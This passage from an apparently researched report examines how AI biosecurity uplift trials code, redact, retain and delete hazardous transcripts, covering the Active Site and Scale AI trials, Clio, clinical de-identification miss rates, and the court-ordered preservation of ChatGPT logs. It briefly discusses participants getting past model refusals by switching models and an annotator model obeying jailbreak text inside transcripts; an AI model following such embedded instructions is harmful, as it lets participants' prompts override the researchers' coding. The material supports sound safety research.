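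This is better than leaving the researchers to judge their own work, but the board was not fully independent. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on it, and the Forum is an industry body founded by AI companies. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation. They do not say the same about publication, and since the board could authorise the paper, it could presumably also have blocked it. This arrangement would come under more pressure if a later trial found a large effect, which AI companies might be less pleased to see published.

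Hong and colleagues do not describe what the board read, what standard it applied or whether it asked for cuts. It is also unclear whether the board would have a say if an outside researcher later asked for the logs.

The public material consists of an appendix to the pre-registration (the researchers' plan, filed before the trial), the statistical analysis plan, and the code for the analysis and random assignment. The paper's data-availability statement lists only the first two. Hong and colleagues print no transcripts and no rules on who may read the logs, what to redact or when to delete them. They count detailed logs of searches and prompting strategies among the study's contributions, but they print only totals and summaries.

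Anyone can recheck the main comparison from the number of people in each arm and the number who finished. Rechecking the estimate of 1.4 takes more data, because the statistical model uses each person's result on each task. Those results would fit in a table of 153 rows and five columns of passes and fails, with no hazardous biology. Hong and colleagues do not state whether their code comes with such a table.

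The Los Alamos pilot shows why these tables are worth printing. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that, given two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with three of the five without it. But their results for each participant show that one of the people who finished in each arm then failed the chemical test for the insulin precursor. The researchers had defined success as passing that test, so only three people with ChatGPT and two without it succeeded. A reader can work this out without seeing any of the participants' chats.

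### What harmless tasks cost in realism

A safe task still has to be hard enough to show whether AI helps. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, since otherwise AI has little room to make a difference. Their own task was too easy, although an expert helped people who got stuck, which may have inflated the results. They suggest making safe tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. These changes keep the materials harmless but make the difficulty partly artificial, so a model that is good at spotting a mislabelled tube may not be equally good at the problems an attacker would face.

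Active Site's sequence was too hard. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete it. The outside forecasters surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected 12% and 27%. They included 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. At the internet arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A task that nearly everyone in the comparison group fails is therefore useful only if a fair number of people with AI can finish it.

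The trial also left out parts of an attacker's job. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified the DNA task. This probably made the bench work easier than it would be for a novice working alone, but it also prevented the trial from measuring whether AI helps people obtain supplies or set up a laboratory. Because the tasks were separate, the trial also could not measure how well AI helps someone join the steps together, a weakness shared by OpenAI's trial. Some of these omissions saved time and money as well as reducing risk, so safety explains only part of the loss of realism.

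The choice of virus also limits the result. Success by many novices would not have shown that they could build something more complicated, such as influenza. Their failure is more informative, since people who cannot complete the easier version are unlikely to manage the harder one with the same help. But the help may improve. In its essay, METR warns that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

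The trial's most important unrealistic assumption may be that novices do the laboratory work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues, describes a different route, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and has it carried out by trained staff or by the robots of a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments to order. The lack of manual skills that held back Active Site's participants would then matter much less. Trained staff might notice a suspicious order, but a trial could also test whether they do, using a harmless design. Participants in such a trial would have to write instructions complete enough for a stranger to follow, so its records would probably be more useful to an attacker than Active Site's. The cloud laboratory would also have a copy of the instructions.

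## Coding hazardous transcripts: redaction and the Scale AI trial

A research team that cannot spare people to read its records can have a language model read them instead. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, did this with some records from the trial it ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In that trial, Zhang and colleagues found that AI greatly improved novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks.

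The trial had 57 participants. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most of them did a single coding task, in one arm only. The tasks came from eight sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory technique to programming problems that took hours.

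Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but the interval they give shows that this number is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18% accuracy, which fits the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as the control group. The plausible range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to between 12% and 27% accuracy, so the effect is large even at the low end.

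### What the annotator model read

The study platform logged participants' conversations with the models, but the coding dealt mainly with text that participants submitted themselves, such as the paragraph of reflection they wrote after each task. Zhang and colleagues coded this text with three tools: a language model, text embeddings and pattern matching. The language model applied a codebook that gave a definition, examples and exclusions for each code. For example, the code for verifying AI output applied only if a participant described an actual check, not if they expressed general doubt. Text embeddings turn passages into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are, and pattern matching searches for fixed forms of text. The paper counts 28 behaviours, of which 21 are yes/no codes and seven are numerical measures such as word count.

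The researchers did not tell the annotator model which arm a text came from, but this blinding was weak because the questions after each task differed by arm. The researchers asked people with AI about the models' strengths and weaknesses, and people without it which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome. Nearly all of the 16 sample reflections in the paper reveal the writer's arm.

Zhang and colleagues do not name the annotator model or report comparing its codes with a human's. A comparison would not have taken long. Participants completed roughly 450 tasks, and their responses averaged about 40 words without AI and 90 with it. If each task produced one reflection, the full set would be around 30,000 words, which a person could read in about two hours.

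Some of the results suggest that a human check would have been worthwhile. The annotator recorded "LLM refusal" for 24.7% of the AI arm and 22.1% of the control arm, which had no language models. The printed codebook does not define this measure, so it may record people who chose not to use a model, or it may be picking up the wrong remarks. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that AI raised the share of responses expressing gratitude by 45 percentage points, with an interval from 4 to 79 points, yet only about 10% of participants in the AI arm expressed any. These two figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the wide interval, the different weights and possibly different sets of responses.

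A harmless table of codes, with one row per response, would let outsiders investigate this.

### Silence and the 89.6% figure

Zhang and colleagues also use this coding to report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the models' safeguards. They present this as their most striking result and conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use.

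The annotator coded the remaining 10.4% as "jailbreak difficulty", which applied when someone wrote about struggling with refusals or safety filters. The 89.6% covers everyone else, including anyone who never met a refusal, got past one easily, or met one and gave up without mentioning it.

The questions after each task didn't ask about refusals, but they did ask for examples of the AI being unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. That gave annoyed participants an obvious place to complain, so when a participant didn't mention refusals, that is some evidence that they had no difficulty with them. The strength of this evidence depends on the share of struggling participants who would have mentioned the problem. If half of them did, the true rate of difficulty was about 21%, and if only a quarter did, it was about 42%.

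There is also evidence that the models sometimes refused. When the researchers gave the longest virology task to four models with no human involved, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants had several models to choose from, so a refusal by one may have delayed them only by the minute it took to open another. That would support the researchers' view of safeguards, but participants' silence doesn't show that it happened.

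The wording of the finding is also stronger outside the body of the paper. The body refers to "no indication of difficulty", but in the abstract Zhang and colleagues write that most participants "reported little difficulty", and Scale Labs, the company's research arm, describes "nearly 90% indicating no meaningful barriers". Both of these versions present participants who wrote nothing about safeguards as having said that the safeguards were no obstacle.

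The 10.4% figure cannot be a share of 57 people either. In the paper's table of codes, all the percentages for the AI arm match whole numbers out of 77, and those for the control arm match whole numbers out of 68. (Active Site's AI arm also had 77 people, by coincidence.) Perhaps the researchers counted a participant once for each task set. In that case, eight of the 77 entries mentioned difficulty, and they could have come from eight people or from two.

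The platform logs could settle most of this. A program could count how often each participant received a refusal, rephrased the request, and moved to another model. Publishing those counts would reveal nothing hazardous. Without the counts or the text, a reader cannot distinguish participants who had no trouble from those who had trouble but did not write about it.

### What machine coding protects and what it adds

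The main benefit of machine coding is that fewer people see the hazardous text. A human coder who reads the AI arm's chats learns much of what the researchers are trying to keep from spreading.

Machine coding is also cheap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to summarise its users' chats, at a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. At that rate, processing 65,000 exchanges like those in the Active Site trial would cost about $32, compared with about $66,000 for human readers.

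But if the annotator model runs on a company's servers, that company receives another copy of every record, possibly including text from a rival company's model. The research team can negotiate a contract that forbids the company from keeping the text, or run a model on its own machines. Models that a small team can run itself are usually weaker, so their codes may be less reliable.

An annotator model may refuse to process a dangerous passage, or a safety classifier may block it. The missing codes would be concentrated in the most hazardous records, which are probably the ones where AI helped most. If the software codes a refusal as "behaviour absent", the trial will understate uplift. The annotator might also follow instructions in the transcript, since participants' jailbreak prompts are designed to change how a model behaves.

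Ordinary misclassification is also a problem, and it does the most damage when the error rate differs between the arms. Zhang and colleagues found that AI access raised the share of responses expressing confidence by 33 percentage points, but they also think many responses from the AI arm contained text written by a model. Models tend to write confidently, so the code may partly measure a chatbot's prose style rather than the participant's confidence. OpenAI's trial had a similar problem, since a text search and GPT-4 gave very different counts of refusals by the experts' model. Someone the team has vetted to see hazardous text should therefore code a random sample from each arm by hand, and the team should report the agreement separately for each arm.

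### Clio: summaries without human readers

Clio shows how far a research team could go in keeping people away from raw text. Tamkin and colleagues built it so that Anthropic could learn how people use Claude without having staff read conversations, which would invade users' privacy and could expose the staff to distressing material.

In Clio, a model first extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private information. A program groups conversations with similar topics and discards any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details, and a further model check removes any group whose summary still contains them. Analysts see only the groups that remain. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics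 with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups.

These are good results, but they come from the company that built the system, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot mathematically guarantee privacy. Three of the four protections also rely on a model following instructions, so a passage that gets past one might get past the others. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries.

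An uplift trial could tell the model to leave out quantities, sequences and methods as well as names. The minimum group size would be harder to adapt. It protects privacy because a topic that hundreds of people discuss does not identify any of them, but a hazardous method is just as dangerous when it appears in hundreds of conversations. In a trial where everyone works on the same task, the most useful method might well form the largest group. The rule would also discard a dangerous shortcut that only one participant found, although that participant may be the most important in the trial.

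Clio also produces patterns across groups of users, whereas a trial has to link each person's actions to their arm and score. A team could stop after the first step and keep a short list of harmless facts about each conversation, such as how many times the participant corrected the model. These facts would be enough to study many questions about how people use AI, but not to judge whether an answer was right.

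### Redacting a transcript for human coders

For questions that need human judgment, the alternative is to redact the transcripts first. OpenAI redacted one published answer by hand, covering some of the text with grey bars. Redacting the transcripts of a whole trial takes five steps.

Redaction first requires a definition of what counts as hazardous. A workable definition names categories, such as quantities, sequences, conditions, suppliers, and corrections to a failed procedure, and gives examples of what to leave alone. "Anything dangerous" is too vague for a program or a person to apply.

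Hospitals remove patients' identities from medical notes before researchers use them, and their experience shows how much depends on this list. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Given only the standard categories from US privacy law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 identifiers that made sense only locally, such as the hospital's abbreviation and the names of its buildings. When the researchers added four local categories to the instructions, it caught 48 of the 61. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because they had chosen the categories by studying the model's mistakes on the same notes. A trial will have local terms too. Zhang and colleagues gave every task set a code name, and people who spend weeks in a laboratory invent nicknames for samples and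 steps. A detector looking for textbook terms would miss them.

Next, software searches the transcripts for passages in each category. It should return the position of each passage and leave the replacement to a simple program, because some language models change other parts of a text when asked to rewrite it. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study of 3,650 hospital records, found that one small model added invented medical history and treatment advice. An invented sentence in a trial transcript would be false evidence about what a participant or a model did.

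The program then replaces each passage with a typed placeholder, a label that gives the category of the missing text. In the sourdough conversation, the model's two explanations would become DIAGNOSIS 1 and DIAGNOSIS 2, and the temperature of the kitchen would become CONDITION 1. Unlike black bars, these labels would let a coder see that the participant supplied a fact and the model changed its diagnosis. If the same passage gets the same label everywhere, the coder can also see that the participant copied the second diagnosis into her notes.

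Some hospitals replace identifiers with realistic substitutes instead of labels. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) replaced names with other names and moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which keeps the intervals between events correct. Substitution makes the notes easier to read and makes any identifier the software missed harder to spot among the fakes. It is a poor fit for hazardous instructions, because the intervals and proportions between steps may be the hazardous part, and a coder who reads an invented quantity cannot know whether the participant's real one was sensible.

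The team also needs a key that connects each placeholder to the original text, in case it has to correct a mistake. A key that lists the removed passages would be a compact collection of the most dangerous details in the trial, sorted by category. A key that contains only positions in the original file is safer, because a thief would need both the key and the file. The team should store the two in different places, with different people in charge of each.

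Finally, a cleared expert checks a sample of the redacted text. A random sample can easily miss rare passages, as it could in the Active Site logs, so most of the expert's time is better spent on exchanges next to a masked passage, exchanges where two detectors disagree, and conversations about the most hazardous tasks. A smaller random sample is still needed to estimate the overall miss rate.

### Screen video and keystroke files

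These steps suit chat logs because the logs are text. Screen video and keystroke files are much harder to redact, and in most cases coders should not receive them.

A four-hour video at ten frames a second contains 144,000 images. Software has to find the text in each one and cover it, even when the participant is scrolling, resizing a window or switching between documents. If the software misses one frame, a viewer can pause there and read the passage. Covering the whole chat window throughout the video is more reliable, but the same text may be visible in the participant's notes, a search box or a small preview of another window.

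Keystroke files can preserve text that the participant deleted. If someone types a dangerous question, deletes it and sends a milder one, the chat log contains only the milder question, but the keystroke file contains both. A simple search may miss the deleted question because people move the cursor, correct spelling and type words out of order. The detector has to reconstruct what was on the screen at each moment and search every version. Keystroke files can also omit pasted text and may record only the keyboard shortcut for pasting, so a file can look clean even if the participant pasted a page of hazardous instructions.

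Most research questions about these files can be answered without reading the text. A program on a secure machine can extract the time spent in each window, the number of characters typed and deleted, the number of pastes and the length of pauses. Coders can work with those numbers while the original files stay locked away.

Having several copies of a passage also increases the chance of a leak. If a passage appears in the chat log, the notes, a 30-minute progress report and the final answer, and the detector has a 98% chance of catching each copy, at least one copy will be missed about 8% of the time. When the software masks a passage in one file, it should therefore search every file for other copies.

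### How much automated redaction misses

There seems to be no published miss rate for removing hazardous passages from trial transcripts. The closest tested precedent is removing identifiers from clinical notes, where researchers compare a program's output with notes marked up by hand and report its recall and precision. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* defines recall as the share of real identifiers that the program finds, and precision as the share of its findings that are real identifiers.

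The best recent systems find most identifiers. In the Texas study by Palacios and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the 5,322 marked identifiers and DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3%. Kuo and colleagues measured recall of 95.0% for a Microsoft service and 92.4% for an early-2024 version of GPT-4. One clinician's recall measured against another's was 98.6%, and every disagreement came from somebody overlooking a word. The system in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) found 98.9% of identifiers in a set of nursing notes without sending any text off-site, but only 95.3% in discharge summaries.

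If 98% of 5,000 hazardous passages were detected, 100 would remain. The table shows the same calculation for several of the measured rates. The studies used different notes and counted in different units, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Hazardous passages missed | Harmless passages masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's system, set to favour recall | 98.9% | 54% | 55 | 4,200 |
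| Clinicians in the study by Kuo and colleagues | 98.6% | 97% | 70 | 170 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, tested by Palacios and colleagues | 98.3% | 70% | 85 | 2,100 |
| Burkin's system, set to favour precision | 96.5% | 83% | 175 | 970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested by Palacios and colleagues | 96.0% | 88% | 200 | 640 |
| Microsoft's service, tested by Kuo and colleagues | 95.0% | 93% | 250 | 370 |

The clinicians are by far the best at catching identifiers without masking harmless text, but having people do the first reading defeats the purpose of redaction. Among the programs, those that missed the fewest identifiers also masked the most harmless text. Moving Burkin's system from its precision setting to its recall setting would mask another 120 hazardous passages, but also about 3,200 more harmless ones.

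A detector that catches an average of 98% of hazardous passages can also miss at least one in most people's records. If the 5,000 passages are spread evenly over 100 participants, each record has 50. The chance that the detector catches all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so roughly 64 of the 100 records would still contain at least one hazardous passage.

The true miss rate for hazardous passages is probably higher than these figures suggest. Dates, which are easy to recognise, made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes. Recall was much lower for items that depend on context. The four leading models found only 50% to 78% of unusual identifiers such as internal codes, and none of the four language models that Posada and colleagues tested found more than 66% of locations. Hazardous passages are more like these items than like dates, because a temperature or a quantity is dangerous only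 as part of a particular procedure. At 78% recall, 1,100 of the 5,000 passages would be missed.

A detector can also miss more when it is used on records from a new source. Posada and colleagues trained a small model that found 79% of hospital names in notes from Stanford, where it was developed, but only 39% in an older collection from elsewhere. Software tested on one trial may likewise perform differently on the next, where the tasks and vocabulary will be different.

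Even the measured rates depend on people having marked the notes correctly. In the Texas study, the language models masked 414 identifiers that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 instances and confirmed that all were real identifiers. When the researchers corrected the annotations on the ten notes with the most disagreement, Claude's recall on those notes with the standard instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. These were the worst cases, so the drop across all 100 notes is presumably smaller. But people marking hazardous content will also miss passages, and a program that misses the same passages can still score well against their annotations.

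Adding models gives limited help. Palacios and colleagues tested 14 setups that used several steps or several models, and none did better overall than a single pass with good instructions. The four best models shared about a fifth of their misses, so a second detector will not catch everything the first one misses.

Readers can also sometimes infer redacted information from the text that remains. In *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, a GPT model could still identify the person in 459 of 784 descriptions after anonymisation. An expert coder or a model may similarly be able to work out a masked step from the steps on either side of it. Masking is therefore most useful against readers who know little about the subject, so coders without specialist training are preferable wherever the coding does not require expertise.

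### How masking can erase an effect

People who remove identities from records usually accept some over-masking. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* prefers it to missed identifiers because it does not make anyone easier to identify. In an uplift trial, however, over-masking can change the result, because the hazardous passages are often the evidence that a participant succeeded.

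In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, coders read redacted transcripts and record whether each person reached a critical step. Forty people in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm actually reach it. Redaction hides the evidence for half of the successes in the AI arm and a tenth of those in the control arm, and the coders mark anything they cannot see as absent.

| | AI arm | Control arm |
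|---|---|---|
| People who reached the critical step | 40 | 20 |
| Successes hidden by the masks | 20 | 2 |
| Successes the coders record | 20 | 18 |

The recorded effect is 2 points, while the true effect is 20. With 100 people per arm, a 20-point difference would be clearly significant, but a 2-point difference would look like chance. If the masks hid more than 55% of the AI arm's successes, AI would appear to lower people's success rate.

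Masking distorts the comparison mostly when it hides a larger share of the successes in one arm than in the other. If it hid half of the successes in both, the coders would record 20 in the AI arm and 10 in the other, and the AI arm would still do twice as well. Unequal masking is likely because people with AI tend to write longer answers with more explicit steps, which gives the software more to mask. The coders will therefore usually miss more of the AI arm's successes, making the model look safer than it is.

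Having coders mark hidden evidence as "cannot tell" is an improvement. Suppose the masks hide nothing except those 22 successes. The coders would then record 20 successes and 20 unclear cases with AI, and 18 successes and 2 unclear cases without it. The true effect must lie between zero and 22 points, depending on how the unclear cases turn out. This range is wide, but it reflects the real uncertainty and shows readers that the masking matters. Dropping the unclear cases would be a mistake, because it would give success rates of 25% with AI and 18% without it, a gap of only 7 points.

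A better remedy is for cleared experts to score accuracy and critical steps before anyone redacts the transcripts. In OpenAI's trial, a Gryphon specialist graded the unredacted final answers, and a team could extend this to the critical steps in the chats. The other coders would then work only on questions that redaction barely affects, such as how often participants asked for an explanation or checked an answer. Only a few people would see the hazardous content, and no one would have to judge text they cannot read.

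If there are too few experts to score every original transcript, they can read a random sample from each arm and measure how often the masks hide a success. The team can then divide each arm's recorded success rate by the share of its successes that remained visible. In the example, 20% divided by 0.5 gives 40%, and 18% divided by 0.9 gives 20%, which are the true rates. A small sample will make the correction imprecise, and the team should include that uncertainty in its final estimate.

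The experts can also put their verdict into the placeholder, so that a coder sees "critical step, correct" but not the method. This preserves the order of events, which matters for questions such as whether the participant succeeded before or after correcting the model. But a full set of verdicts shows which parts of a conversation are worth stealing, so these transcripts need tighter control than those with plain labels.

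Heavy masking can also undo the blinding. If 80% of the AI arm's records have more than ten masks and only 20% of the control arm's do, a coder can guess the arm correctly 80% of the time by counting masks. A coder who expects AI to help may then read ambiguous passages more generously in the AI arm. Chat logs reveal the arm regardless of masking, so blinding is realistic only for material that both arms produce, such as notes and final answers.

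For that material, the team can merge neighbouring masks and make every mask the same length, so that their number and size reveal less. It can also remove remarks about using AI, and assign the chat logs and the notes to different coders. The team can easily test whether these steps worked by asking coders at the end to guess each participant's arm. If they do much better than chance, the team should publish that result alongside the codes.

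## How long records are kept, and the court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

The original transcript still exists after redaction, so the research team has to decide when to destroy it. Destroying it early leaves less time for someone to steal it. If an archive has, say, a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in is about 6% over three years and 18% over ten.

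The argument for waiting to delete records is that doubts often surface after publication. OpenAI's two counts of refusals by its research-only model differ, and no one can resolve the discrepancy unless the company still has the conversations. Once a developer retires a model, the logs may also be the only evidence of how it answered.

### What research rules require

Lawmakers and funders wrote most retention rules with fraud, audits and privacy in mind, so the main rules treat hazardous and harmless transcripts the same way.

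The Common Rule, the US regulation on human subjects, applies to research that most federal agencies conduct or fund. It requires an institution to keep the ethics board's records of a study for at least three years after the study ends. These are mainly proposals, sample consent forms, minutes and correspondence. The rule doesn't list raw transcripts, so a team could delete its chats the day after the trial without breaking it.

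Under federal grant rules, a grantee must keep the records of its award for three years after submitting the final financial report, and longer if a lawsuit or audit begins before the three years end. These records probably include the data behind the results.

The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, can generally consider allegations about the previous six years. Its rules count raw data as research records but set no general period for keeping them. A team that deletes its transcripts in year two could therefore struggle to answer an accusation in year five. Under the current rules, a researcher's knowing destruction of records after learning of an allegation is evidence of misconduct, so a team is better off setting its deletion schedule in advance than deciding as it goes.

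The German Research Foundation, a large public funder, expects researchers to archive the raw data behind published findings for ten years. It accepts a shorter period if they explain why, so a team with hazardous transcripts can destroy them sooner and still comply.

Under the storage-limitation principle in EU and UK data protection law, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. It may keep the data longer if it does so solely for scientific research and has suitable safeguards. The law still applies to transcripts in which codes replace participants' names if the team can connect the codes to people. Because the law protects only the participants, it lets the team keep a truly anonymous transcript forever, however dangerous its contents.

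| Rule | Period | Raw transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | At least 3 years after the study ends | Not listed |
| US federal grant rules | 3 years after the final financial report | Probably covered |
| US Public Health Service misconduct rules | Allegations generally reach back 6 years | Count as research records, with no fixed period |
| German Research Foundation code | Normally 10 years | Covered, with justified exceptions |
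| EU and UK data protection law | No longer than necessary, with a research exception | Covered while identifiable |

### The provider's copy

The company that runs the model keeps its copy of the prompts and answers for the period set in its own terms, regardless of the team's retention schedule.

Business customers usually connect to a model through an API, an interface that lets other software use it. OpenAI's *Your data* gives a default of up to 30 days for the API logs that the company uses to detect abuse. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Some features store data separately. For instance, requests submitted as a batch stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them, including any transcripts that a team submits this way for coding.

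Anthropic also deletes ordinary API prompts and answers within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* But if its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. When a user sends feedback, such as a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. A participant who gives one answer a thumbs-down could therefore make that exchange outlast the rest of the trial's logs.

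Google has used a 55-day retention period for the prompts and answers it logs to detect abuse of its paid Gemini API. Google's cloud platform has separate terms.

A trial of weapons-relevant skills is likely to trigger the classifiers, because its participants ask the kinds of questions that developers designed them to catch. Suppose a trial using Anthropic's standard terms ended on June 30, 2026. The ordinary logs would be gone by July 30, but flagged chats could remain until mid-2028 and their classifier scores until mid-2033, so the most hazardous exchanges would be kept longest. Running the models without classifiers, as in the Active Site trial, may not prevent this longer retention, because a company can also scan stored logs without blocking anything.

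One way to keep hazardous content out of a provider's records is a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this to customers it approves, but not for every feature. After written notice, it may also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

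Anthropic has gone further with its most capable models, the Mythos class. Under a rule in force since June 9, 2026, it keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It does not allow zero retention in any workspace that can access the models, and it keeps the data longer during a safety investigation. Anthropic argues that it needs stored data to catch people who spread an attack over many requests, and it expected customers to dislike the rule.

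OpenAI is trying to detect the same attacks without holding readable text, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. Its system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. That would suit an uplift trial well, since the team could destroy the keys on its own schedule. But the description comes from OpenAI, so a research team would want an outside security review before relying on the system.

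Anthropic has a good reason for keeping logs, because catching real attackers matters more than deleting a trial's spare copies. But uplift trials are most useful on the strongest models, and those are the models whose provider may refuse to delete logs immediately.

### The 2025 preservation order

Every provider's deletion promise also has an exception for legal duties. In 2025 a copyright case showed how much that exception can cover.

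The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might show the chatbot reproducing their articles. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused their request to preserve all of the logs but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users wanted these deletions and that many privacy laws provided for them.

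By May the news organisations had submitted evidence that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of chats, and the company had still not said it would keep them without an order. On May 13, the order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

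OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. Sidney Stein, the district judge, also left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A research team that destroys records without first writing down a reason should expect similar suspicion.

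OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied only to some types of customer account.

| Affected | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| API without zero retention | API with zero retention |

OpenAI had never stored the prompts and answers of zero-retention customers, so it had nothing to preserve, and their exemption did not depend on a promise to delete.

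OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had identified.

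OpenAI describes the remaining archive as data from April to September 2025, although the order came in mid-May. The archive probably reaches back to April because OpenAI waits 30 days before permanently deleting a chat. A chat that a user deleted in late April was still on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived, so OpenAI had to keep it.

Active Site's trial, in the summer of 2025, took place entirely while the order was in force. Unless its participants used exempt accounts, OpenAI had to keep any of their conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The participants were in Massachusetts, so the European exception would not have covered their data. Some of the trial's chats could therefore still be in a legal archive that the researchers could not have planned for. OpenAI restricts that archive to a small legal and security team whose access it audits, which makes theft less likely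 but gives the researchers no control over the copy.

### Handing over 20 million chats

The same case later moved from preserving records to disclosing them, which is a separate step. The news organisations first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the smaller set as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers.

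OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only relevant conversations. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI then complied and, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, masked personal and other private information and set up controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

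These protections would do little to keep hazardous information from readers. The masking was for names, passwords and similar details, so it could leave a dangerous biological method in the records. The readers were outside lawyers and their technical consultants, whom the parties chose for a copyright case.

The handover led to another dispute in July 2026, when the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted billions of ChatGPT responses in violation of the preservation order and hidden its ability to search its data. *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* (Crane-Newman) reports these claims for the New York Daily News, which is one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI's answer of August 14 also denied violating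 the order.

The plaintiffs also complain that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. If they are right, the masking did the same harm as over-masking in an uplift trial, on a much larger scale. Either way, the dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to confirm what a provider has kept, deleted or masked.

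Researchers should treat a provider's deletion date as the earliest date on which the data might disappear, because a court can order the company to keep data that its contract requires it to delete. The team may also have to keep its own files longer than planned, because US litigants must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once they anticipate a lawsuit.

In the US, a Certificate of Confidentiality gives some protection against disclosure. The National Institutes of Health issues these certificates automatically for relevant research it funds, and other researchers can apply for one. A certificate generally bars researchers from handing over participants' identifiable, sensitive information in a legal proceeding unless the participants consent. It protects people's identities but does not classify the biology in a transcript as secret, and it may not cover the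 provider's separate logs.

### Deleting every copy

When a user deletes a file, most computers only mark its space as free, and recovery software can often retrieve the contents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, covers more reliable methods in its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which it revised in September 2025. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, and it distinguishes three levels:

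- **Clear** protects against ordinary recovery software, for example by overwriting the data.
- **Purge** protects against laboratory recovery techniques and may leave the device usable.
- **Destroy** makes the device unusable as well, for example by shredding or melting it.

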